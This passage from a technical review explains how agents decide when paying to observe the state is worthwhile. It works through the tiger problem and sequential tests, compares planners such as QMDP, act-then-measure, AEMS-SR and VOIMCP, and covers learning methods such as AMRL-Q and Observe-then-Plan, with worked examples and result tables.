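Reisinger and Tam find that a longer time since the last test can also be a reason not to test, in a model of HIV treatment with four strains of the virus, two drugs and one-day steps. For a stable patient on the right drug, a test becomes worth its price only 15 days after the last one. For an untreated patient in worse condition, a test is worth its price immediately and remains so for 53 days. After that, the patient has probably died, and the chance that a test could still help no longer justifies the cost.

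People may observe too often. In an experiment described in *Supervisory sampling and control*, participants predicted a randomly fluctuating signal and paid for each sample. They tended to avoid long intervals between samples, even when long intervals were optimal.

### Two listens can pay when one doesn't

In the flipping-state example, the myopic rule failed because one look improved many guesses. It can also fail when there is only one final decision but the agent needs several observations to change its mind. The standard illustration is the *tiger problem*, used in *Planning and Acting in Partially Observable Stochastic Domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998). An agent faces two doors, one hiding a tiger and the other a reward. It gains 10 points for opening the door with the reward and loses 100 for opening the door with the tiger. It can also listen for the tiger, which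 loses it 1 point and indicates the correct side 85% of the time.

Suppose the agent can also walk away for a payoff of 0, and the game ends when it opens a door or leaves. At first, it gives each door a 0.5 probability of being safe. The payoffs are the same as for deleting the folder, so it should open a door only if it is more than 10/11, or about 90.9%, sure that the door is safe.

After one listen, the agent is 85% sure. Opening the door would be worth 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5, so it walks away whatever it hears. One listen is therefore worth 0 and reduces the reward by 1, so an agent with a myopic rule leaves without listening.

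Suppose the agent listens twice. Both results are right with probability 0.85² = 0.7225 and both are wrong with probability 0.15² = 0.0225. If they agree, the agent is about 97% sure and opens the door. If they disagree, its belief returns to 0.5 and it walks away. Listening twice therefore has an expected reward of 0.7225 × 10 − 0.0225 × 100 = 4.975, before subtracting 2 for the listens.

The first listen is worthless for the same reason as the 90% folder check at p = 0.99. When there are finitely many actions, each is best over a whole region of beliefs, so a shift in belief too small to leave that region is worth nothing. *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information* (2024) traces this point to Radner and Stiglitz in 1984.

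So the first listen adds nothing and the second adds a lot, which is the opposite of diminishing returns. *Paradoxes in Learning and the Marginal Value of Information* describes a consequence for picking the best of many options with a limited number of measurements. It is often better to ignore some options completely than to measure each one a little, even if they all look identical at first.

The first listen is worthless because the agent can walk away. Heesen (2013), in *How Much Evidence Should One Collect?*, analyses a similar problem without a safe default. A scientist has to accept or reject a proposition, initially thinks it equally likely to be true or false, and considers both errors equally bad. Heesen shows that if one observation isn't worth its cost, no number of observations is. The scientist starts on the border between the two choices, so the first result always determines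 which one looks better.

Even then, a myopic rule can stop too early. If the agent in front of the doors can't walk away, the first listen is clearly worthwhile. The second can only confirm the first or return the agent to 50:50. Neither result gives it a reason to switch doors, so the second listen has no value on its own. A myopic agent therefore stops after one listen and opens a door that has a 15% chance of hiding the tiger.

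### Listening until the evidence is strong enough

The agent can keep listening until it has heard the tiger a certain number more times on one side than on the other, rather than fixing the number of listens in advance. The results below are for the version with the option to walk away.

| Lead required | Average number of listens | Chance the door is safe | Expected return after costs |
|---|---|---|---|
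| 2 | 2.68 | 97.0% | 3.99 |
| 3 | 4.24 | 99.5% | 5.16 |
| 4 | 5.70 | 99.9% | 4.19 |

The best rule is to listen until the agent has heard the tiger three more times on one side than on the other. This is a *sequential probability ratio test*, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. Each sound from the left multiplies the odds that the tiger is there by 0.85/0.15, or about 5.7, and each sound from the right divides them by the same number. The agent stops when the odds reach an upper or lower limit, which here means a probability of 0.9945 or 0.0055 that the tiger is on the left.

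Wald and Wolfowitz (1948), in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, proved that no other test with error rates as low needs fewer observations on average than the sequential probability ratio test. For example, the agent that waits for a lead of three listens 4.24 times on average and finds the safe door slightly more often than an agent that always listens nine times and goes with the majority, which finds it 99.4% of the time.

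Heesen points out that the stopping thresholds depend on the reliability of the evidence and the ratio of the loss from an error to the price of an observation, but not on the agent's prior opinion. An agent with a strong prior opinion uses the same thresholds but starts closer to one of them. Heesen finds that an agent that starts at 50:50 should never take more than one observation if the loss is no more than 13 times the price. Even at 100 times the price, it should never wait for a lead greater than four.

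When a listen costs more than about 2.49, an agent that can safely walk away should do so immediately, without listening at all.

The original tiger problem has no such option, and after each door is opened, the game restarts with the tiger placed at random. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra found that the best long-run policy is to wait for a lead of only two, or five if listening is 65% accurate. A lower threshold makes sense because every extra listen also delays the next round. Counting the door opening as a step, waiting for a lead of two yields an average reward of about 1.08 per step, compared with about 0.98 for a lead of three.

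### Observing later can change what to do now

The option to observe later also affects which control action is best now. In an appendix, Avalos and colleagues give an example in which the agent chooses between two actions and can then look at the state, losing c in reward for each look. After action 1, it can get 5 without looking or 10 with two looks, so action 1 is worth max(5, 10 − 2c). After action 2, it needs one look to get 9, so action 2 is worth 9 − c.

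An agent should choose action 1 both when it sees everything for free, for a return of 10, and when it can never look, for a return of 5. But if each look costs 2, action 1 is worth 6 and action 2 is worth 7. Action 2 is best whenever the cost of a look, c, is between 1 and 4. Similarly, a software agent might prefer a slightly worse repair that it can verify with one expensive test to a better repair that needs two.

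The agent therefore can't always choose its control action first and then decide whether to observe. The act-then-measure method, for example, picks the action as though the state were about to become visible, so it would choose action 1 here at every price.

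## How can a planner work out when to observe?

The Bellman equation for paid observation includes everything relevant to deciding whether to observe. To use it, a *planner*, the program that works out the agent's actions, needs the value of every belief the agent might reach. Even when the transition probabilities and rewards are known, there are usually far more beliefs than the planner can evaluate.

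### Why planners take shortcuts

In the sepsis simulator, the clinician picks one of eight treatments at each step and then sees either a blank or one of up to 720 states. Each step therefore has up to 8 × 721 = 5,768 combinations of treatment and signal, and five steps have up to about 6 × 10¹⁸. In general, as Laouar and colleagues note, |A| actions and |O| possible signals produce (|A| · |O|)ᵈ histories of d steps. Researchers call this growth the *curse of history*.

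Exact observations make planning much easier, because the planner can merge histories that share the last test result and the treatments since. This leaves about 3.4 million beliefs over five steps, which a computer can handle, but about 10²⁰ over twenty. The number grows so large because the agent may go a long time without observing, and each series of treatments leads to its own belief.

An agent that only watches has relatively few possible beliefs. *Age of Incorrect Information for Pull-Based State Estimation of General Markov Sources* (2026) studies a monitor that is penalized for sampling a process. Its belief depends only on the last state it saw and the time since then, even when some of its requests fail. With 720 states and twenty steps, it has 14,400 possible beliefs.

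When the agent also acts, the planning problem itself is hard. Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that planning over a fixed number of steps in a POMDP is PSPACE-complete, which makes it at least as hard as every problem in NP. Planning is still hard when the agent must pay to observe. If c is so high that the agent never looks, the planner has to find the best fixed series of actions without any observations, which is already NP-hard.

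Planning is easier in some special cases. *Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs* (2026) covers problems that are "decodable", which usually means that recent signals reveal the state. Planning time for these problems grows faster than any polynomial but slower than an exponential. An agent that skips observations to save money normally loses decodability.

### A shortcut that never pays to look

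The most common shortcut is *QMDP*, which Littman, Cassandra and Kaelbling introduced in 1995. It supposes that the agent is uncertain now but will see the state from the next step on. The planner first solves the ordinary MDP, in which the state is always visible:

Q_MDP(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) maxₐ′ Q_MDP(s′, a′)

It then averages these values over the current belief and picks the action with the highest average, Σₛ b(s) Q_MDP(s, a). Solving an MDP is faster than solving a POMDP, and the planner needs to do it only once.

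Now let the agent choose pairs ⟨a, m⟩, where m = 1 means paying to look. Looking does not change where the state goes next, and QMDP assumes that the agent will see the next state anyway. So in every state

Q_MDP(s, ⟨a, 1⟩) = Q_MDP(s, ⟨a, 0⟩) − c

The averages over any belief also differ by c, so QMDP's value for looking is exactly c lower than its value for not looking, however uncertain the agent is and however much depends on its next choice.

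The tiger problem shows the effect of this flaw if we add a free action, "wait", to the version in which the agent can walk away. QMDP assumes that the agent will know where the tiger is after any action that doesn't end the game. Waiting is then worth 10, listening 9, and opening a door −45 when the tiger is equally likely to be behind either one. The agent waits, learns nothing, and so keeps waiting forever.

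Without the "wait" action, the same agent listens, because listening is its only way to let time pass. It opens a door once doing so is worth more than 9, which requires 99.1% confidence, or three more sounds from one side than the other. This happens to be the best rule for this game, so good behaviour on one task is weak evidence that a planner accounts for the value of information.

Searching a few steps ahead reduces QMDP's failure to value observations. *From POMDP Theory to Deep RL with Particle Filters* (2026) describes a planner that simulates observations down to a fixed depth and uses QMDP values only at the bottom of the tree. It can assign value to an observation that improves a choice within the tree, but not to one that helps only with later choices.

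### Act-then-measure

*Act-then-measure* uses QMDP for the decision it handles well and treats looking separately. Krale and colleagues designed it for the ACNO-MDP, in which the agent chooses its control action and its look together and sees the resulting state. At each step the planner does the following:

1. It scores each control action a by Σₛ b(s) Q_MDP(s, a) and picks the best.
2. It predicts the belief b′ that this action will lead to if the agent doesn't look.
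3. It calculates the measuring value of a look and pays for one if the result is at least zero.
4. It sets the belief to the state it saw, or to b′ if it didn't look.

The measuring value in step 3 is

MV(b, a) = −c + γ Σₛ′ b′(s′) [ max_ã Q_ATM(s′, ã) − Q_ATM(s′, ã_b) ]

Here ã is a pair of control action and look, Q_ATM is the value of taking a pair and then following act-then-measure, and ã_b is the pair with the highest average value under b′. The square brackets contain the loss to an agent that doesn't look and so has to use ã_b in every state, instead of choosing the best pair for the state it finds.

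In the paper's small example, the agent expects to be in state s₀ with probability 0.8 and in s₁ with probability 0.2. Action a₀ earns 1 in s₀, action a₁ earns 1 in s₁, and the wrong action earns nothing. With no discounting, an agent that doesn't look takes a₀ and expects to earn 0.8. If it looks first, it always picks the right action and earns 1 − c, where c is the cost of looking. The measuring value is the difference, 0.2 − c, so the agent should look if c ≤ 0.2.

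The formula works there because only one decision remains. When observing would help with several decisions, the formula can give it too low a value. The term Q_ATM(s′, ã_b) is the value of taking ã_b in a state the agent knows, so using it for an agent that didn't observe s′ assumes that the agent will choose every action after ã_b as if it had. Krale and colleagues offer a proof that this makes no difference, but they overlook that later actions can depend on s′ only if the agent has observed it.

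The error appears with just two guesses in the flipping-state example. Suppose the agent starts at 50:50 and a look costs 0.7. Looking before the first guess makes that guess certain and the second 90% reliable, so the agent expects 1.9 correct guesses instead of 1, and the look is worth 0.9. The formula counts only the 0.5 it adds to the first guess and returns a measuring value of −0.2, so the agent doesn't look and earns 1.0 on average instead of 1.2. For longer runs of such guesses, the formula is the same as the myopic rule.

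The planner can fix this by calculating the value of not looking from the belief b′ itself, as the measuring value M(b) in the previous section does. But it then has to calculate values for beliefs as well as for states, which the shortcut was meant to avoid.

### How much act-then-measure can lose

Krale and colleagues prove that act-then-measure loses at most the price of looking at every step. If V* is the return of the best policy and V_ATM the return of act-then-measure, then

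V* − V_ATM ≤ Σₜ γᵗ c

The proof starts from an agent that observes at every step and uses QMDP's control actions. Its return is exactly Σₜ γᵗ c below the return with free observation, which no policy can exceed. Act-then-measure uses the same control actions but chooses when to observe, so it should do at least as well as an agent that always observes.

The claim "should do at least as well" assumes a correct measuring value, which the printed formula doesn't always give. But the bound also holds for the less computationally demanding version that Krale and colleagues suggest for practical use, which replaces Q_ATM with Q_MDP. If that agent observes, it incurs the measuring cost c and then acts as well as a fully informed agent. If it doesn't, its rule keeps the expected loss from its next action, measured by Q_MDP and discounted by one step, below c. So each step adds at most c to the total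 loss, discounted to the time of that step.

An agent can lose the full amount. In the paper's counterexample, one action leads to a state, s_ε, where the agent never needs to look and earns very slightly less than the best possible reward. The other leads to one of two states, where the agent can earn the best reward if it knows which one it is in. QMDP assumes this knowledge will be free, so it rates the second action slightly higher. The agent then has to look at every step. If the best reward is 1 per step and c is 0.3, it nets 0.7 per step instead of almost 1.

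The bound's usefulness depends on the size of the rewards. With γ = 0.95 and no fixed end, the discounted sum is 20c, so if an episode can earn at most 1, the bound is uninformative once c reaches 0.05. Krale and colleagues expect little harm where c is small compared with the reward for the episode. In a deterministic world with a known start, QMDP's assumption is true.

### Searching a graph instead of a tree

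To avoid such losses, a planner has to consider future observations when it chooses its control action. General-purpose planners can do this in principle. POMCP, which David Silver and Joel Veness published in 2010, simulates many possible futures from the current belief and builds a tree of the histories it reaches.

Krale and colleagues found that POMCP handles costly observations badly. It estimates the value of new branches by acting at random, which includes paying for many pointless observations. Forbidding observations in this random phase solves that problem. A harder problem is that an expensive observation deep in the tree also lowers the average score of the actions that led to it, which can keep the search from trying good branches. POMCP also stores a treatment with a test and the same treatment without one as separate actions, so it has to simulate each of them even though both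 affect the patient in the same way.

Avalos and colleagues built AEMS-SR for problems where the agent also receives free, imprecise signals and can request the exact state just before acting. It extends AEMS (Anytime Error Minimization Search), a 2007 planner by Stéphane Ross and Brahim Chaib-draa. AEMS keeps an upper limit U(b) and a lower limit L(b) on the value of each belief b in its tree. It repeatedly expands the belief at the edge of the tree that seems to contribute most to the gap between the limits at the root, until time runs out or that gap is small enough.

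State requests make this tree grow much faster. In an ordinary POMDP, expanding a belief adds |A| · |Ω| nodes, one for each pair of action and signal. When the agent can request the state, the planner also needs a separate branch for every state it might find, so it adds (1 + n) · |A| · |Ω| nodes, where n is the number of states the agent considers possible. With four actions, five signals and ten possible states, one expansion adds 220 nodes instead of 20, and this increase repeats at every level of the tree.

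Most of these branches are duplicates. Once the agent has seen that the state is s, its prospects are the same however it got there. AEMS-SR therefore keeps a single node for each fully known state and links to that node from every request that could reveal the state. Since a request made after the agent leaves s can reveal s again, the links can form loops, and the tree becomes a graph.

The loops complicate the choice of which belief to expand. AEMS weights each belief's gap by the probability of reaching it, discounted by the number of steps. In a graph, there may be infinitely many routes to the same belief, and AEMS-SR has to add them all up:

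Ψ(b₀, b) = Σₕ γ^{d(h)} P(h)

where h runs over the routes from the root b₀ to b, and d(h) is the length of the route. It gets this sum from a set of linear equations. For example, suppose the discounted probability of reaching a known state directly is 0.4, and that of returning to it from itself is 0.5. Then Ψ = 0.4 + 0.5Ψ, so Ψ = 0.8. AEMS-SR merges only fully known states, because comparing every new belief with all the others would take too long.

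Avalos and colleagues prove that, given enough time and valid limits, this kind of search finds a policy within any chosen distance ε of the best. The planner can get the lower limit from policies that repeat one action whatever happens. QMDP provides a valid upper limit because it assumes a fully informed agent, which never needs to observe, and no real agent can do better.

The *fast informed bound*, a tighter upper bound for ordinary POMDPs, can fall below the true optimal value when the agent can pay to see the state. Suppose the state is random at each step, the right action earns 1, the wrong one loses 1, and the free signal is uninformative. The fast informed bound is 0 at a 50:50 belief, but an agent that pays 0.1 to look at each step nets 0.9 per step, for a discounted total of 18 when γ = 0.95. AEMS-SR uses a corrected bound, FIB-SR, which includes the option to pay to see the state.

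### What the graph buys

Avalos and colleagues tested AEMS-SR on two grid worlds. In RobotDelivery, a robot receives a reward of 1 for each package it delivers and can leave at any time. It must work out which of several corridors holds the next package, and it can observe the state for a penalty of 0.1. A new package sometimes spends time in a waiting area first, so observing too early is wasted. In Tag, the robot chases fleeing prey. It receives a reward of 10 for a successful tag, a penalty of 10 for a failed one, and a penalty of 1 for each move or observation.

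The average returns below are for one second of computing per action. In the last column, the planner also tightened its stored limits as it went along, using what it learned about known states.

| Task | POMCP | AEMS | AEMS-SR | AEMS-SR, tightening limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RobotDelivery, 3 corridors | 0.97 | 0.98 | 2.50 | 2.03 |
| RobotDelivery, 5 corridors | 0.95 | 0.96 | 1.45 | 2.21 |
| RobotDelivery, 7 corridors | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 2.16 |
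| Tag | −17.47 | −5.35 | −4.50 | −4.53 |

A return just under 1 in RobotDelivery means that the robot left immediately, without delivering anything or requesting the state. POMCP and plain AEMS did this in every version. With three corridors, AEMS made 152 expansions per second and AEMS-SR made about 20,000, which largely explains the difference in their results. Tightening the limits helped AEMS very little because it expanded too few beliefs.

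More computing time did not always help. With three corridors and tightening limits, the average return fell from 2.33 at 0.1 seconds per action to 2.03 at one second. Avalos and colleagues found that robots carrying a package sometimes kept walking into a wall. Walking into the wall delays the delivery by only one step, so its value was almost the same as that of moving on, and small errors in the calculation determined which action the robot chose. The ε guarantee applies to the value the planner calculates for one decision, and a tiny error can add up to a large loss if the agent repeats it at every step.

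The observation cost c also affects how hard the search is. When Avalos and colleagues raised it to 0.25, AEMS-SR still delivered packages when there were three corridors, but left immediately when there were five or seven. The search follows the option with the highest upper limit on its value. If that limit is too optimistic for acting without observing, the planner must search enough to lower it before it explores observing. When time is short, the planner can therefore overlook the value of observing, as QMDP does.

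### Ignoring observations to save computing

Laouar and colleagues study a different problem, in which the agent receives every signal without penalty but planning for all the possible signals takes time. In their Laser Tag task, a robot measures its distance to the nearest obstacle in each of eight directions, which gives about 1.5 million possible sets of readings. A planner that creates a separate branch for each set runs out of time before it has planned many steps ahead.

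The planner VOIMCP (Value of Information Monte Carlo Planning) makes two copies of each action. The closed-loop copy branches on the signal that follows. The open-loop copy replaces the signal with a blank, so it has only one branch. These pairs look like the ⟨a, m⟩ pairs of an ACNO-MDP, but both copies earn the same reward, and there is no fee for observing.

Without a fee, a perfect planner would never prefer to ignore a signal. VOIMCP creates that preference with κ, the fraction of the value that an agent may lose by ignoring a signal. As it simulates futures, it scores each action by its average return so far, Q̄, plus a bonus for actions it has rarely tried. It subtracts κ|Q̄| from the score of each closed-loop copy of an action, in which the agent uses the signal.

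This deduction is a poor substitute for an observation cost. With κ = 0.02, the planner ignores signals worth up to 1 when the expected return is 50 and up to 10 when it is 500, even though a blood test costs the same in both cases. The deduction also affects only which branch the planner chooses, whereas a real fee lowers the return and so affects earlier choices too. To make VOIMCP account for fees, a designer would have to subtract c from the reward of every closed-loop action.

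The regret bound from the previous section limits what the agent can lose by ignoring signals. The bound is κ/(1 − γ) times the largest return possible over the same number of steps, or 20% of that return when γ = 0.95 and κ = 0.01.

Laouar and colleagues also prove that as the planner runs more simulations, its average estimate approaches the value of the best policy under this rule. At the fastest rate they prove, the error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of simulations. If κ shrinks as the planner becomes more confident, the estimate approaches the true best value instead.

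VOIMCP earned a higher average reward than all the other planners tested on three tasks: Laser Tag, tracking a moving target across a 10 × 10 grid, and a version of RockSample, in which a robot collects valuable rocks and avoids worthless ones. Each planner ran between 100 and 1,000 simulations per decision, and the results are averages over 1,000 trials. VOIMCP used κ = 0.01 for Laser Tag, 0.03 for tracking and 0.02 for RockSample, but it beat the other planners with any value from 0.01 to 0.2. Letting κ shrink increased the reward by at most 3.44%, 2.52% and 4.06% respectively.

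The tree statistics support the explanation that VOIMCP performs better because it searches further ahead. Its trees had fewer branches per node and were deeper than those of every planner except one that ignored all signals. On RockSample, even that planner beat PO-UCT, the tree search used in POMCP, which branches on every signal it encounters. With so few simulations, searching deeper improved performance more than planning for each signal did.

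A planner that gives a bonus to actions with high-entropy observations performed worst on all three tasks. Laouar and colleagues point out that such observations may have nothing to do with the reward. Information gain does better in *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for rho-POMDPs* (2026). In one of its tasks, the agent can scan a 6 × 6 grid before committing to one of 36 answers. With 1,000 simulations, a planner that scored scans by information gain did better than POMCP, which succeeded only 6.1% of the time. In this task, almost any reduction in uncertainty about the state makes a wrong answer less likely. That isn't true of every task, since a robot gains nothing by learning the quality of a rock it will never visit.

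If an observation is valuable only after a long series of good actions, VOIMCP's early simulations may miss its value. The planner may then keep choosing the open-loop copy and never detect that value.

### Choosing between the three

| | Act-then-measure | AEMS-SR | VOIMCP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free signals | None | Imprecise | Imprecise |
| Paid observation | Exact state after the action | Exact state before the action | None |
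| What it needs | The solved MDP | All probabilities, plus limits on the values | A simulator |
| Guarantee | Loses at most the price of looking at every step | Within ε of the best policy, given enough time | Loss limited by κ, given enough simulations |
| Work per decision | An average over states and one comparison | A search through beliefs | Hundreds of simulated futures |

Act-then-measure suits problems where the fee for observing is low and there is little time to plan, provided that no control action creates a lasting need to observe. AEMS-SR is better when control actions differ in how much observation they will require later. However, it has to store and update full beliefs, and Avalos and colleagues tested it on at most 842 states. VOIMCP can handle far more signals because it samples them, but an agent can't use the published version to decide whether a test is worth its fee.

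The test results can't be used to rank the three planners, because each ran on different tasks and against different rivals. An AEMS-SR agent could run on an ACNO-MDP with few changes, since the two timings differ little when there are no free signals. Comparing it directly with act-then-measure would show how much act-then-measure loses by using a shortcut that takes less computation.

### Other planners from 2026

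A planner can identify the best action without calculating exact values. Kong and Indelman (2026), in *Open-loop POMDP Simplification and Safe Skipping of Replanning with Formal Performance Guarantees*, calculate a lower and an upper bound on the value of each first action. They get the lower bound by assuming that the agent ignores its signals at certain points in the tree, and the upper bound by assuming that it sees the full state at certain points, which applies QMDP's assumption to part of the tree. If one action's lower bound is above every other action's upper bound, that action is also best in the original problem. Otherwise, the planner restores the real signals at some of those points and recalculates the bounds.

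Kong and Indelman also work out when an agent can carry out several actions without replanning, because replanning would lead to the same actions whatever it observed. If observations are exact, an agent with this guarantee should not pay for one until the end of the series, because an observation then reveals the current state and makes any earlier one redundant.

*When and Which Sensor to Observe?* (2026) adds a choice between sensors. A monitor lists every belief it could reach over the next few steps, finds the series of observations with the lowest expected cost, makes the first one and then plans again. It must assume something about costs beyond the last step, and the list grows exponentially with the number of steps.

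*Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) applies a planner of this kind to software agents that don't know whether an earlier operation took effect, as when a payment request times out. The planner searches through the possible results of each action, including checks. It ranks actions first by the probability of verified completion, then by how well they meet the approved obligations, and finally by cost.

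With this ranking, the designer doesn't have to decide how much money a completed task is worth. But the agent considers cost only when actions give the same probability of completion, so it would choose a $500 check that raised that probability from 99.0% to 99.1% over a free action that left it unchanged.

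## How can an agent learn when to observe?

The planners in the previous section were given the transition probabilities and the rewards. A clinician with a new drug lacks this information, as does a software agent in an unfamiliar codebase. Such an agent can use *reinforcement learning*, which means improving its policy by trial and error from the rewards it collects. An observation then shows the agent not only where it is now but also what its last action did, which helps it predict the effect of that action next time.

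Krale and colleagues call an observation *exploitative* if the agent makes it to choose its next actions better, and *exploratory* if the agent makes it to improve its model of the world. Knowledge of the transition probabilities stays useful as long as those probabilities don't change, so an agent should pay for exploratory observations early, while it has many episodes left in which to use what it learns. Exploitative observations may remain worth paying for indefinitely, because knowledge of the current state becomes outdated.

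### AMRL-Q learns to stop looking

AMRL-Q, which Bellinger and colleagues published in 2020, adapts an older algorithm called *Q-learning*. Q-learning keeps a table with one entry, Q(s, a), for each state and action. The entry is a running estimate of the return from taking action a in state s and acting well afterwards. AMRL-Q has an entry for each pair ⟨a, m⟩ of control action and look, and updates it after every step:

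Q(s, ⟨a, m⟩) ← Q(s, ⟨a, m⟩) + α [ r − C(m) + γ max Q(s′, ·) − Q(s, ⟨a, m⟩) ]

The maximum runs over all pairs available in s′, and the learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the entry moves towards the new estimate. If the agent looked, s′ is the state it saw, and the agent adds the transition to a table of counts from which it estimates P. If it didn't look, it samples s′ from its estimate of P and continues as if it were in that state.

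The designer sets the initial entries for looking to a small positive value, typically 0.1, and the others to zero, so that the agent looks early on. The agent picks the pair with the highest entry, except when it occasionally picks at random.

If the estimates of P become accurate, s′ has the same distribution whether the agent observed it or sampled it from those estimates. The average of r + γ max Q(s′, ·) is then also the same, and only C(m) differs. The entry for looking therefore settles exactly c below the entry for not looking in every state, and the agent stops looking except when it chooses at random.

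This happens because the table has a single set of entries for state s, so it cannot record whether the agent knows it is in s or is only guessing. QMDP has the same flaw for the same reason. Krale and colleagues reach the same conclusion about the slightly different version of AMRL-Q they describe, which assumes the most likely next state and updates both entries after each step.

When the effects of actions are certain, an agent should learn to stop observing altogether. On a chain of 11 states with a reward at the far end and a cost of 0.05 per observation, Bellinger and colleagues' agent stopped observing in fewer than 30 episodes. It learned the route about as fast as ordinary Q-learning, which observes at every step.

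When actions have uncertain effects, the initial value determines how long the agent keeps looking. On slippery Frozen Lake, a grid of ice and holes where the agent may slide sideways, Bellinger and colleagues had to initialize the entries for looking to 10 so that the estimates of P had time to settle. The agent began to give up looking after about 1,000 episodes. A larger initial value would delay this, but the agent would still be looking because of that value, not because looking is useful. In the flipping-state example at c = 0.3, an agent that has given up looking averages 0.5 per step, when it could average 0.807.

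One remedy is to tell the agent whether its information is fresh. *Balancing Information with Observation Costs in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bellinger, Drozdyuk and colleagues, 2021) does this for standard algorithms that use a neural network instead of a table. When the agent doesn't observe, it receives the last state it saw, with a flag that marks it as old. The network can then give a state different values depending on whether the agent has just seen it.

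One test of this approach used CartPole, in which the agent earns 1 point for each step it keeps a pole upright on a moving cart, for up to 200 steps. If each observation deducts 0.3 points, an agent that always looks nets 140. The trained agents netted about 170 by looking at every other step.

The agents also observed on every other step when the cost was 0.1 or 0.2, so their policy depended on whether observing had a cost but not on how large the cost was. The flag marks information as old but doesn't give its age, and the agents had no memory to keep track of it. A network with memory needed only a few observations per episode on CartPole, though its results varied widely between runs on two harder tasks.

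### Observe everything first, then plan

Nam and colleagues avoid AMRL-Q's flaw by separating the learning from the decision about when to look. Their algorithm, Observe-then-Plan, has three steps:

1. For N episodes, the agent pays to see the state at every step and steers towards combinations of state and action that it has seldom tried.
2. It estimates P and R from the frequencies and average rewards in this data.
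3. It gives the estimates to a POMDP planner, which decides when to look from then on.

The data from the first step remains valid in the third because observing doesn't affect how the state changes. The planner works with beliefs, so it can account for whether the agent knows the state or is only guessing.

Nam and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the resulting policy has an expected return within ε of the best possible after a number of episodes that is at most

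O( S⁵ A² H⁵ R_max³ ι⁴ / ε³ ), where ι = O( ln( SAH / (δε) ) )

Here S and A are the numbers of states and actions, H is the number of steps in an episode and R_max is the largest reward. The proof first derives how accurate the estimates of P and R must be for the planner to value every policy correctly, then how many visits to each state and action give that accuracy. EULER, a known exploration algorithm, guarantees the required number of visits within N episodes. Earlier guarantees for learning in POMDPs didn't cover this case because they apply only when signals always carry some information about the state, and the blank signal ⊥ carries none.

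The bound is of theoretical interest because it grows only polynomially, but it is too large to use for choosing N. For the sepsis simulator, with 720 states, five steps and ε = 0.1, it exceeds 10²² episodes even before including the constant and logarithms. Nam and colleagues explored for 1,000 episodes in their experiment.

They compared Observe-then-Plan with three other learners. ACNO-POMCP learns the model and plans with it at the same time, DRQN is a general-purpose network with memory, and EULER-VI looks at every step. The average discounted returns after 2,000 episodes were:

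| Cost of a look | Observe-then-Plan | ACNO-POMCP | DRQN | EULER-VI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.740 | 0.625 | 0.593 | 0.638 |
| 0.10 | 0.754 | 0.602 | 0.593 | 0.492 |

Keeping the patient in hospital for all five steps without tests earns 0.693, and only Observe-then-Plan did better. The averages come from three training runs. Observe-then-Plan scored slightly higher when the penalty for observing was larger, which must be noise or planning error, since a larger penalty can't help an optimal agent.

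Both the bound and the scores leave out what the agent pays while it explores. A fee of 0.1 on each of five steps comes to 0.277 per episode, two-fifths of the 0.693 that five ordinary days earn. Over 1,000 such episodes, the fees add up to 277. The finished policy gains 0.061 per episode over the 0.693 policy, so it would need about 4,500 more episodes to earn them back. Nam and colleagues acknowledge the omission and suggest that later work minimise *regret*, the total loss over the whole of learning. They add that experimenting this freely on patients in intensive care may be unethical, and that an agent could learn from existing records instead.

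An agent can't count visits to continuous states because it never returns to exactly the same one. For these problems, Nam and colleagues built ACNO-A2C, which learns and acts at the same time. It represents the belief by a set of *particles*, each a guess at the state. When the agent observes, every particle is set to the observed state. Otherwise, a learned transition model randomly picks a plausible next state for each particle. The model learns only from steps on which the agent observed. A second network summarises the particles, and the standard A2C algorithm learns a policy from the summary.

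The experiments used CartPole, with an observation cost of 0.4, and Mountain Hike, in which the agent follows a ridge across a plane, with an observation cost of 0.5. ACNO-A2C learned a better policy than DVRL in about half the time. DVRL is a similar learner, but it has to learn what a blank signal means. An agent that always observed learned at least as quickly as ACNO-A2C because it never had to deal with uncertainty, but its observation costs left it with a lower final return. Results are averaged over five runs.

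### A test with a known answer

Krale and colleagues' Dyna-ATMQ separates the two reasons for observing at every step. To learn P, it observes the first 20 times it tries an action in a state, provided it is certain which state it started from. Without that certainty, it would learn nothing about P from observing, because it wouldn't know where the transition began. In all other cases, it observes only if the measuring value from the act-then-measure rule is at least zero. Between real steps, it also trains on 25 simulated steps drawn from its learned model. A variant called ATMQ omits this simulated training.

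To check whether a learner can judge the value of an observation, Krale and colleagues built an environment small enough to solve by hand. From the start state, one action leads to a good state with probability p and to a bad state otherwise. Repeating that action ends the episode, with a reward of 1 in the good state and 0 in the bad one. The other action returns the agent to the start state from any state, so an agent that knows it is in the bad state can try again.

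An agent that never looks expects to earn p. Let V be the expected return of an agent that looks after every attempt. It pays c, earns 1 with probability p, and is back where it began with probability 1 − p. With no discounting,

V = −c + p + (1 − p)V, which gives V = 1 − c/p

Looking is worthwhile if 1 − c/p is at least p, which means c ≤ p(1 − p). With p = 0.8, the limit on c is 0.16. The limit was 0.2 in the previous section's simpler example, where the agent could act correctly in either state after one look. Here the agent has to look again after a bad result, so it needs 1/p = 1.25 looks on average, which lowers the limit to 0.2/1.25 = 0.16.

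The learners' average returns over the last 50 episodes of five training runs appear below, with the average number of looks per episode in brackets.

| Cost of a look | Best possible | ATMQ | Dyna-ATMQ | AMRL-Q | Observe-then-Plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.94 (1.25) | 0.94 (1.30) | 0.93 (1.34) | 0.82 (0) | 0.94 (1.18) |
| 0.10 | 0.875 (1.25) | 0.76 (0.50) | 0.86 (1.14) | 0.80 (0) | 0.81 (0) |
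| 0.20 | 0.80 (0) | 0.78 (0.11) | 0.82 (0.16) | 0.78 (0) | 0.79 (0) |

AMRL-Q never looks, as expected from its update rule. The other methods differ in the middle row, where looking costs 0.10. Dyna-ATMQ still looks and earns 0.86, while Observe-then-Plan has stopped looking and earns 0.81. ATMQ looks only two-fifths as often as the best policy and earns less than an agent that never looks, so Dyna-ATMQ's simulated practice matters here.

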